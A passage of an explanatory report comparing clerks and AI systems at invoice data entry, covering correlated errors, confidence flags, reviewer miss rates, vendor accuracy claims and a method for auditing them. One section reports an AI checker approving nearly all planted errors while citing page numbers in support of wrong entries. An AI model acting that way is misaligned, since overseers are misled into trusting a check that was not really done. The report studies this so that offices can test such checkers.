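People's errors also coincide, even when they work separately. The classic evidence comes from programmers. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more test cases.

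Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many cases as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analyzed affected programs from both universities, so these faults did not come from one teacher or one group of friends.

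The students had misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but not that it is useless.

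Clerks in the same office have even more in common. They may have the same trainer, written rules and badly labelled screen. If both clerks entering a record mistakenly put the delivery date in a field labelled only "date", their entries will match and double entry will not reveal the error.

Even people with nothing in common tend to fail on the same hard items. In the invented example, suppose the clerk and the AI system make all their errors on the tenth of invoices that are poor scans. The clerk then gets 10% of those 1,000 fields wrong, and the AI system gets 6% wrong. If their errors are independent within the poor scans, both will be wrong on 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 6 fields a week. That is ten times the 0.6 expected if errors are equally likely on every invoice. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this kind of correlation remains even though a human reviewer shares no components with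 an AI system.

People may still be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for people across three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison probably favors people, because the right answer to each item was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any mistake most people made would have counted as correct.

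### Pairing a clerk with a model

A person and a model have different weaknesses, so they may check each other better than two models would. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The errors of groups of three people correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, while the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, correlated at 0.60. A single person's errors would probably have correlated less with the models' errors, because taking the majority answer of three people removes some random slips. People and models were each wrong on more than a third of these difficult judgements, so the figures are a poor guide to copying invoice numbers.

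People were much less useful as a check when they saw the model's suggestions. They correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong when working alone, but only 20.6% when shown three suggested answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions Sonnet had got right. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove the suggestions caused the change. Still, an office that wants two independent readings should have the clerk enter the invoice before seeing the model's version.

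A clerk who sees the model's answer first may also give too much weight to the fact that they agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect: treating two sources as independent confirmation when their evidence overlaps. For example, if a clerk and a model both work from the same OCR text, their agreement does not show that the OCR software read the invoice correctly.

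Asking a model to think differently from people is not a reliable solution. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in forecasting, with prompts that told models to correct human errors, argue the opposite case or rely on different information. The prompts were meant to produce a negative correlation, so that the model would tend to err in the opposite direction from people, but only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task did so.

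A clerk and a model are likely to err more independently than two models when the models' errors come from something that does not affect the clerk, such as a file format or a confusing layout. They are also likely to err more independently than two clerks when the clerks' errors come from local habits that are not in the prompt. A clerk-model pair loses this advantage when the page is hard to read or when both follow the same faulty rule. None of these studies compares the three kinds of pair on clerical work, so an office has to make the comparison itself.

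To do so, it could have two clerks and two models enter the same 10,000 fields without seeing one another's work, and then have a reviewer establish the right values. Nogueira and colleagues give a simple baseline for the number of errors that two workers should share by chance:

expected shared errors = A's errors × B's errors ÷ number of fields

The table shows invented results for clerks who make 100 errors each and models that make 60 each.

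| Pair | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, in the test | Same wrong value | Fields that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clerks | 1 | 15 | 9 | 176 |
| Two models | 0.4 | 24 | 20 | 76 |
| Clerk and model | 0.6 | 8 | 5 | 147 |

If someone correctly settles every difference, 5 errors remain with the clerk and the model, 9 with the two clerks, and 20 with the two models. The two models agree on 99.2% of fields, more than any other pair, so a buyer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the pair with the most remaining errors. The two models do save work, since a person has to settle only 76 differences instead of 147.

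The office should repeat the test over several weeks, because the difference between 5 and 9 could easily be chance. It should also count the invoices affected, since one bad scan can produce several shared errors. Counting clear invoices and poor scans separately will help show the cause. If errors still coincide on the clear invoices, the reason is probably an instruction, a habit or a shared tool.

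Such a test is possible only because clerical errors are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, such as life-critical software. An office can detect strong dependence between two clerks' errors within a few weeks. Confirming that the clerks are nearly independent would take longer, because they would share only about one error a week.

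An office can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. An office could ask two models, in separate runs, whether an invoice is dated February and whether it is dated March. This method would miss the error on the invoice from the supplier with the unusual dates if both models consistently read 2026-03-02 as March 2, because neither would contradict itself.

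Finally, someone should look at the shared errors one by one. If most of the 20 identical errors in the table came from that supplier, a line in each prompt explaining its dates could remove them. The two models together might then leave fewer errors than the clerk and the model together.

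## Silent errors, flagged errors and the value of checking

When two readings of an invoice differ, the office knows which field to check. A single clerk or AI system can also show the office where to check by flagging doubtful fields. A system that flags well can leave fewer errors in the accounts than a more accurate system that flags nothing.

### Four possible outcomes

Every field is either right or wrong, and either flagged or not. Suppose the AI system at the invoice desk (System A) gets its usual 60 of the week's 10,000 fields wrong. It flags 500 fields, including 40 of the wrong ones.

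| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 460 | 9,480 | 9,940 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of fields the system completes without flagging them, here 95%. The silent error rate is the share of unflagged fields that are wrong, 20 ÷ 9,500, or 0.21%. The false-flag rate is the share of correct fields that the system flags, 460 ÷ 9,940, or 4.6%. Even at that rate, 460 of the 500 flags, or 92%, are false alarms.

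System A gets 60 fields wrong, 40 of them among the 500 it flags. A reviewer checks the flagged fields and corrects 90% of the wrong ones, so 24 errors remain in the accounts: 4 flagged and 20 silent. System B gets only 40 fields wrong but flags none, so all 40 errors remain. System A therefore leaves 40% fewer errors in the accounts than System B, although it makes 50% more.

This result depends on how many flagged errors the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrected only half of them, both systems would leave 40 errors, and if the reviewer corrected fewer, System B would be the better choice.

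If each review takes 30 seconds and staff time costs $30 an hour, a review costs 25 cents and the week's 500 reviews cost $125. System A leaves 16 fewer errors than System B, so the office pays about $8 for each error it avoids. That is cheap if a typical error is a wrong payment, but expensive if it is a misspelled street name. If each review took two minutes, the office would pay about $31 per error avoided.

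The office could instead spend the $125 on checking 500 randomly chosen fields from System B. These would contain two errors on average, so about 38 errors would remain after the check. System A's flags are worth paying for because 8% of its flagged fields are wrong, compared with 0.6% of all its fields.

### How systems choose what to flag

The simplest signal is the model's confidence. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many systems report the probability the model gave each one. A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence in each field from 0 to 100. Another method is to run the same invoice several times and flag any field where the answers differ.

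Other signals come from outside the model. A program can check that the net amount and the tax add up to the total, that a date exists, or that a bank account number has valid check digits. It can also search the invoice text for the value, since the model may have invented a value that does not appear there.

Researchers often score such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct field gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested several signals on fields that OpenAI's GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at the Singapore bank OCBC with two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms.

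| Signal | AUROC in Kumar's test | AUROC in the tests by Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | – |
| The model's rating of its own confidence | 0.692 | 0.550 to 0.736 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.544 to 0.728 |
| Many signals combined | 0.928 | 0.908 to 0.996 |

The model's own confidence rating and agreement among runs were both weak signs that an answer was correct. A model can give the same wrong answer five times and rate its confidence as high. In one case that Jin and colleagues describe, Gemini confused a document's sender with its recipient and rated its confidence at 95%. In another, it mistook the print time for the date of issue and rated its confidence at 94%.

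The combined scores were much better, partly because they drew on evidence about the page. Kumar found that signals from the OCR software alone, such as how clearly it could read the value, scored 0.896. The model's token probabilities scored 0.880 when a program trained on known answers combined several statistics about them instead of using only their average. Jin and colleagues also compared each value's position with where the same field had appeared on similar past documents. This helps most with regular suppliers and least with layouts new to the system.

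Rules such as checking that totals add up helped little in the tests by Jin and colleagues, because most of the wrong values had a valid form and the documents had no account numbers with check digits. Checking a total also can't detect a wrong supplier name. Still, such rules take almost no effort to run, and they would catch the invoice error that changed the tax from 2.32 to 4.32.

The researchers in both studies tested their own methods, and Kumar's final test had only 267 fields. Both methods also had to be trained on fields with known correct answers, which an office could get from a few thousand checked invoices but would lack if it had never checked any.

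A high AUROC shows that a score puts fields in a useful order, but not that its percentages are accurate. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the fields it rates at 90% are right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring this with the Brier score, among other methods:

Brier score = the average, over all fields, of (p − y)²

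Here p is the stated probability that a field is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A field rated at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Confidence ratings can have a good Brier score and still be useless for flagging errors. If System B rated every field 99.6% likely to be right, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 99.6% of its fields are right, and its Brier score would be an excellent 0.004. But no threshold could separate its 40 wrong fields from the others, because all 10,000 would have the same rating.

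The same paper advises measuring confidence for the unit the office acts on, whether that is a token, a field or a whole document. An office that pays invoices automatically needs to know the chance that every field is right. The paper also warns that an average can hide poor calibration in one group of documents or fields. In Kumar's test, for example, the scores were well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text.

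### Choosing a threshold

An office that has a confidence score for each field must choose a threshold below which someone checks the field. A higher threshold sends more fields to the reviewer and leaves fewer silent errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the office tries three thresholds on System A and the reviewer corrects 90% of the flagged errors each time.

| Fields flagged | Coverage | Wrong fields flagged | Silent errors | Errors left after review | Weekly cost |
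|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 20 | 40 | 42 | $25 |
| 500 | 95% | 40 | 20 | 24 | $125 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 54 | 6 | 11 | $500 |

With 100 flags, System A leaves more errors than System B. Going from 100 to 500 flags removes 18 more errors at about $6 each, and going from 500 to 2,000 removes about 13 more at about $30 each. The office should stop adding flags when finding the next error would cost more than leaving it in the accounts.

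Jin and colleagues measured this trade-off on real output. They set a maximum error rate for unflagged fields and used documents with known answers to find a threshold that would meet it. The table shows the coverage they achieved by combining all their signals and the output of both models.

| Documents | Up to 5% of unflagged fields wrong | Up to 10% wrong | Up to 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
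| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |

With only the models' own confidence ratings, coverage at the 10% limit was between 0.1% and 7%. The combined method was a large improvement, but even its strictest limit allows five times the clerk's error rate of 1%. An accounts department that wanted to match the clerk would still have to check these fields.

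The main obstacle was how often the models were wrong in the first place. Only 52% to 64% of the extracted fields matched the reference, partly perhaps because names and addresses had to match almost exactly. Even perfect flags can't turn a wrong field into a right one, which sets a ceiling:

highest possible coverage = share of all fields that are right ÷ (1 − accepted silent error rate)

On the real invoices, Qwen got 51.7% of fields right. With a 10% limit on silent errors, its coverage could not exceed 0.517 ÷ 0.9, or 57%, so the 49.4% that the two models achieved together is better than it looks. A buyer can use the same formula to check a vendor's figures. For example, a system that gets 80% of fields right cannot reach 90% coverage with 1% silent errors, because the maximum is 81%.

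### Whether clerks notice their own errors

Clerks also flag fields, by asking a colleague, phoning the supplier or putting the invoice aside. The data entry studies count the fields clerks got wrong but not the questions they asked, so they give neither coverage nor a silent error rate for people. The closest evidence is the bladder cancer comparison, in which clinicians sometimes gave a number the paper did not establish.

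Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to give people little or no credit for checking their own work unless the details of the task justified it. The student experiment supports this advice, since comparing the screen with the paper barely reduced errors.

People catch more errors when the task itself reveals them. Swain and Guttmann noted that if a worker can't do step 5 without having done step 4, the worker will always discover that step 4 is missing. Similarly, software that blocks saving an invoice without a due date reveals every blank date. It doesn't reveal wrong dates, though, and it may tempt the clerk to invent one.

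The clerk's questions also affect the comparison with AI. If the clerk asked a colleague about doubtful fields before anyone counted the 100 errors, those errors are what remained after review, and the matching figure for System A is 24, not 60. The office should include the colleague's time in the cost of the clerk's work, as it includes the reviewer's time in the cost of System A's.

### How often checkers miss errors

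The reviewer's 10% miss rate for flagged errors comes from THERP, which uses that rate for routine checking with a written list and different rates for other kinds of checking. The last column shows how many of System A's errors would remain, including its 20 silent ones.

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Errors left from System A |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on, such as repeating a measurement | 0.01 | 20 |
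| Special one-off check, such as of a novice's work | 0.05 | 22 |
| Routine, with a written list | 0.10 | 24 |
| Routine, without a written list | 0.20 | 28 |
| Reading instructions to a colleague while checking the colleague's work | 0.50 | 40 |

A second routine checker also has a 0.50 chance of missing each error the first one missed. At the invoice desk, the second checker would find two of the four remaining flagged errors. Swain and Guttmann gave no credit for a third checker, because people don't expect to find errors in work that others have already checked.

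Swain and Guttmann had no measurements of checkers in nuclear plants, so they relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. A 10% miss rate matches the best of those inspectors. They considered that rate reasonable because checking in a plant is usually more active than inspecting goods, and the checker knows what to look for. A reviewer as poor as the worst inspectors would correct only 12 of System A's 40 flagged errors, leaving 48 errors in total, more than System B.

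In one experiment they cite, experienced electronics inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. After the sixth, the inspectors found essentially nothing new. They knew it was an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so repeated checks in ordinary work would probably find less.

Some managers worry that workers become careless when they know someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann thought this carelessness would rarely, if ever, cancel out the benefit of checking. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many for checking to have no benefit.

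#### Rare errors

In the studies, inspectors detected a smaller share of defects when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they only looked at the items, and when they had to find several kinds of defect. All three conditions apply to someone who reads through an AI system's entire output. Only 0.6% of System A's fields are wrong, and the errors could be missing digits, swapped dates or invented invoice numbers.

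Flags help with this problem because about one in 12 fields in the reviewer's queue is wrong (8%), instead of one in 167 (0.6%). But errors in the queue become rarer as the system improves. If a new version made a tenth as many errors but flagged just as many fields, only 4 of the 500 flagged fields would be wrong, and the reviewer might start to miss some of them.

This is an inference from factories of the 1950s and 1960s, where the goods and the inspectors also differed in other ways. An office can test it by adding a few known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

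#### Trust

Checkers also miss errors because they trust the worker, as Swain warned about the radio operators. Swain and Guttmann added that a trusting checker often fails to "see" an error in plain view. A checker may be more careful with a novice's work, which is why THERP uses a lower miss rate for checks of that work. So an AI system with a good record could get less careful checking than a new clerk. Likewise, in the test by Shi and colleagues, when people could see a model's suggestions, they did worse on the questions it had got wrong.

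Trust can lead people to skip a check altogether. In THERP, if a worker has not carried out a spoken instruction, the supervisor has a 90% chance of wrongly believing that it was done. Supervisors seldom check, because workers nearly always do what they are told. A manager who approves a batch of invoices without opening any of them provides similarly little protection against errors.

Swain and Guttmann saw a similar failure in an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up how tight a bolt should be, then watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler tightened the bolt. Instead, he asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler turned the wrench while watching the inspector's face rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that the inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of a wrong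 setting by a factor of ten.

The office equivalent is a reviewer who reads the AI system's value, glances at the invoice and clicks "approve". The check would be more like THERP's hands-on kind if the reviewer typed the flagged value before seeing the system's answer, and the extra time may be manageable for 500 fields a week.

### AI as the checker

An AI system can check a person's work without getting bored, but Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved almost everything. A researcher had extracted information from ten documents about planning policy. The team then planted errors in the results, including wrong publication dates, entries moved to the wrong column or document, and unrelated sentences. They told the model to compare the entries carefully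 with the documents.

Claude found 2 of the 39 errors. It found one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four unrelated sentences, but none of the moved entries. It often cited page numbers to support wrong entries, which could easily persuade a busy reader that the check had been thorough.

Claude also raised many false alarms. When it reviewed the original results, before anyone had planted errors, it proposed 53 changes, and the researchers thought only 12 might be useful. Many of the others would have added something that was already there. If it had reviewed System A's flagged fields with the same 5% success rate, it would have corrected 2 of the 40 errors.

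The test conditions made the task harder for Claude, which received five documents at a time with long instructions and a prompt the team had deliberately not fine-tuned. The team ran the trial in autumn 2024, so the model is now very old. The result is a good reason to test an AI checker before relying on it, but it is weak evidence of what a current model would find.

Models did better when all the evidence was in one small file. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, the median model found 9, and the weakest, a small version of GPT-4o, found 2. Many models found wrong formulas but missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. A clerk could make that error by dropping a zero, so a model that checks formulas well may still check data entry poorly.

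A harder test contained four errors in formulas for classifying triangles and gave one point for detecting each error and one for fixing it. The best model scored 3 out of 8. No model noticed that two of the formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle. Neither score measures how often the models flagged correct cells, which an office would need to know before paying someone to check every flag.

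Newer models have also superseded Thorne's. In a more recent study, from 2026, Jin and colleagues used AI as a checker in a different way, with two models reading each document independently. When the models disagreed, the method kept the value with the higher combined score. On real invoices, with a 10% limit on silent errors, coverage rose from about 40% with one model to 49% with both.

Kumar used one model with two prompts. When asked for the value of each field, the model tended to invent values for absent fields. When asked to list whatever values it found in the document, it tended to miss inconspicuous ones. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. Nobody has compared these methods directly with asking a model to approve finished work, but a model that has to produce its own value can't simply approve the existing one.

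### Reimbursement claims in Portugal

A government office has also tested flagging on a large scale. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese program that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. The program received about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application.

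GPT-4o read the documents, and the system compared the results with what the applicant had claimed. If the two matched, it marked the item "No Verification Needed". If they differed, for instance when the claim gave an invoice value of €1,323 and the invoice showed €1,254, it marked the item for a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in unsupported formats, which the system also sent to the reviewers. Processing an application cost about €0.09 and took 90 seconds.

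Marques and colleagues tested the system on 200 applications, with about 7,000 items. They report that 88% of its outputs were correct and that 76% of verifications needed no human. The 76% includes outputs that were obviously wrong, such as those with a misplaced digit. A person still has to look at an output to notice such an error, so the figure is not coverage in the usual sense. By this definition, every correct output should also count as needing no human, which would make the figure at least 88%. The two percentages must therefore have been counted or averaged differently.

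The silent errors here are discrepancies that the system failed to notice. Marques and colleagues call these "false positives" and say they were rare. Many other studies would call a missed discrepancy a false negative, so a buyer comparing such reports should check how each one defines the terms.

Reviewers became 20.1% more productive, much less than the 76% might suggest, because they still had to do the manual checks and the rest of the evaluation. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which may mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But both results come from comparing the periods before and after the system arrived, and reviewers may also have improved with practice.

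Trust was a problem here too, but in the opposite direction. Some experienced reviewers estimated that the system saved them up to 40% of their time. Others lost confidence in it after seeing errors, even though most of these were minor or false alarms. Marques and colleagues had prioritized avoiding false alarms because each one gave the reviewers more to check. Raising fewer flags to avoid false alarms risks letting more real errors through, but raising too many may lead reviewers to ignore them. If the reviewer at the invoice desk stopped looking at System A's flags, all 60 of its errors would remain.

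## How to audit a vendor's accuracy claim

A vendor who advertises "99.5% accuracy" has left out most of what a buyer needs to know. The buyer has to ask what counted as an error, which documents the vendor tested, whether people corrected the output first, how many fields the system completed without help, and what human error rate the vendor used for comparison. Advertisements seldom include all of this information, but they often contain enough numbers to check whether a claim is internally consistent.

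### Two claims from vendors' websites

*Data Entry Error Rates* (2026), published by the document extraction software vendor Lido, gives a field accuracy of 96% to 99% for manual entry and 95% to 99.5% for AI extraction. These ranges overlap so much that a buyer can't tell from them whether switching to AI would increase or reduce errors. Lido's stronger claim is that accuracy rises above 99.5% when people review the 5% to 15% of values with the lowest confidence scores.

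Exceeding 99.5% accuracy after review would be hard at the bottom of Lido's range. A system that is 95% accurate gets 500 of 10,000 fields wrong, and fewer than 50 of those errors can remain. Even if the system flags all 500, a reviewer who corrects 90% of them leaves 50. At the top of the range, the system is already 99.5% accurate before review. The claim may well hold for documents in between, but Lido gives no test results that would show which ones.

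Lido also writes that double entry removes at least 90% of errors. Lido puts the error rate for manual entry at 1% to 4%, so double entry would leave at most 0.1% to 0.4%. That is about as good as the AI system with a reviewer, though at twice the labor cost.

Lido also claims that an operator who makes 0.5% errors at 9 a.m. makes more than 3% by 4 p.m. It cites no source, and elsewhere it says error rates double by the sixth hour of continuous typing. The HEART review puts peak reliability at about 4 p.m. Both could be true, because a clerk who has typed all day may be tired at an hour when a rested person does best. But a sixfold rise is much larger than the 2.4-fold difference the review gives between the best and worst hours of the day. An office that records when clerks enter each invoice can check the claim for itself.

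DigiParser's *Manual Data Entry Error Rate* (2026) includes a chart comparing a manual error rate of 3.5% for invoices with an automated rate of 0.05%, which is 70 times lower. But the 3.5% is an upper bound, and the text puts manual entry at 1% to 4%. The text also gives automated accuracies of 99.9% for standard invoices and 99.5% for varied ones, which means error rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, not 0.05%. Compared with the lowest manual rate of 1%, automation would reduce errors by a factor of 2 to 10, rather than 70.

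DigiParser says it chose the conservative end of each range when studies disagreed, but that is hard to reconcile with its chart, which uses the upper bound for people. It also says error rates below 1% are effectively unreachable by hand keying alone, but the pooled rate for single entry in clinical research is 0.29%, and the diabetes consortium's certified typists got 0.1% of fields wrong. DigiParser's listed sources are mostly other companies that sell automation, so a buyer who follows them may find more sales material rather than a measurement.

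| Question | Lido | DigiParser |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error? | Any mistake in a field | A wrong field, with no detailed rules |
| On which documents? | Accuracy varies with quality and complexity; no test set | "Standard" and "varied" invoices; no test set |
| Before or after human review? | 95% to 99.5% before; above 99.5% after | Not stated |
| What share of values needs no review? | 85% to 95% | Not stated |
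| Compared with which human error rate? | 1% to 4%, from studies it mostly does not name | 1% to 4% in the text; the upper bound in the chart |

A buyer can't tell from these figures whether either product is good, and should ask for the test results behind them before running its own test.

### Accuracy claims that led to enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has taken action against Workado over an accuracy claim that did not hold for customers' own documents. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate. The model's training suited it only to academic writing, but customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of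 the time.

CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* also reports that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and did not build or train it. The 53.2% figure came from the developers' own test data. A vendor who builds a product on someone else's model should therefore be able to say whether the accuracy figure describes the model or the product, and what material was used to test it.

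The 53% figure covers only texts written by AI. An FTC official called the detector no better than a coin toss, but a detector that recognized 53% of AI texts and never flagged human writing as AI would be much better than that. Judging the whole product also requires its error rate on human writing.

The FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing.

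In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment. The dispute was over what the company had counted. According to the press release, Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were likely inaccurate. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit, though the two categories presumably differ.

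A hospital would also have to know what the 100,000 refers to. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries. Either rate would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs and find none. At one minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work.

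The settlement runs for five years and included no fine. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces must disclose what each advertised metric means and how it was calculated. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figures. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It also pointed out that no industry-wide scale exists for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair point, but without such a scale, a buyer needs the vendor's own definition even more.

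Other cases concern human help that customers or investors did not know about. Presto, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, said in August 2023 that the system took over 95% of orders without human intervention. A few months later, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, the company's filings indicated that people had to help with about 70%. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found in 2025 that the rate Presto reported for its own technology counted orders taken without help from restaurant staff. Those orders still needed substantial help from workers elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India.

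Department of Justice prosecutors made a more extreme allegation against the founder of nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. They alleged that its real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". A system like either of these could easily pass an accuracy test, because people would be doing the work. An invoice vendor with hidden reviewers could likewise have a low error rate, and the buyer would learn nothing about the software.

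More recently, the FTC has moved away from restricting tools that someone might misuse and toward policing false claims about AI products. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of the writing tool Rytr. In December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order barring Rytr from offering a review-generating service. In 2026 it reached a settlement with Air AI that includes an $18 million judgment. The charges were mostly about earnings and refunds, but the FTC also alleged that the company had misrepresented its services' performance and efficacy.

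In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Most of it concerns companies that steer a system's answers toward undisclosed aims. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that mistakes due to the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concerns. But DiResta explains that a company may still deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely errors are. Under this proposal, a vendor whose system gets 2% of fields wrong would raise concerns mainly if it had advertised an error rate of 0.1%.

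### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require vendors of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to state each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. That level must be appropriate, but the article sets no minimum figure and does not require a comparison with people.

The duty is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

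Few purely clerical systems will have to comply. The listed uses include filtering job applications, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, but not entering suppliers' invoices. Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The Act's preamble gives examples of such tasks, including turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicates.

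Software that copies an applicant's income from a form into a benefits database could therefore be exempt, unlike software that uses the income to decide who qualifies. Yet the applicant could lose the benefit over a wrong digit in either case. An office that buys data-entry software will usually have to ask for accuracy figures in the contract, because the Act won't require them.

### Running the test

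The audit starts with the written rules on errors, blanks, formats and weights that any fair comparison needs. The office should also decide whether it is testing the software alone or together with its reviewers.

Next, the office should draw its own random sample from a list of every document it received over several months, including at least one month-end, because a folder of "typical invoices" will probably contain the tidy ones. It should also include extra documents of rare types. If only a tenth of invoices are poor scans, a random sample of 300 will contain about 30, too few to judge accuracy on poor scans. The office could instead test 150 clear invoices and 150 poor scans.

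At the invented error rates used earlier, 0.2% on clear invoices and 4.2% on poor scans, the AI system would get about 3 fields wrong on the clear invoices and 63 on the poor scans. That is 66 of 3,000, or 2.2%. To find the error rate for its normal mix of documents, the office has to give clear invoices nine times the weight of poor scans, which brings the rate back to 0.6%.

The vendor should not see these documents before the test. It will reasonably want examples for setting up the system, and the office can provide a separate batch. Once the vendor's servers have processed the test invoices, the office can't be sure the vendor hasn't seen them, so it should leave some invoices out of the first test and save them for later ones.

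Planted errors help test whether the process catches the most dangerous mistakes, which are rare. The office can make test invoices with a missing invoice number, a total that does not match its lines, or a changed bank account, and see whether the system flags them. It can also test the reviewer by putting wrong values into the review queue. If the office plants 60 errors and the process catches 54, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. Planted errors should be no easier to spot than real ones. The office must exclude them from the overall error rate, because it chose how many to plant, and remove them before the payment run.

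The current staff then enter the same invoices under normal conditions, with their usual tools and checks. A reviewer settles the differences between the staff's entries and the system's without knowing which is which, and also checks a sample of the fields where the two agree.

The auditor has to account for every document, including any that the system rejected or only partly read. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend recording, with each piece of audit evidence, whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They describe a service that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped exactly at its own size limit. Its record of what it had read was authentic but did not cover the rest. An AI system that reads only the first page of a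 long invoice could likewise leave an authentic record that omits the remaining pages.

For a test of 300 invoices, the results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Result | Clerk | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields before review, of 3,000 | 30 | 18 |
| Fields flagged for review | 0 | 150 |
| Silent errors | 30 | 6 |
| Invoices with at least one wrong field | 24 | 9 |
| Most wrong fields on one invoice | 3 | 7 |
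| Errors that would misdirect a payment | 0 | 1 |

The AI system looks better on most rows, but it made the only error that would have sent money to the wrong account. One case is too few to estimate how often that happens. The office should find out whether the error was silent and test more invoices with unusual bank details.

### How many fields to check

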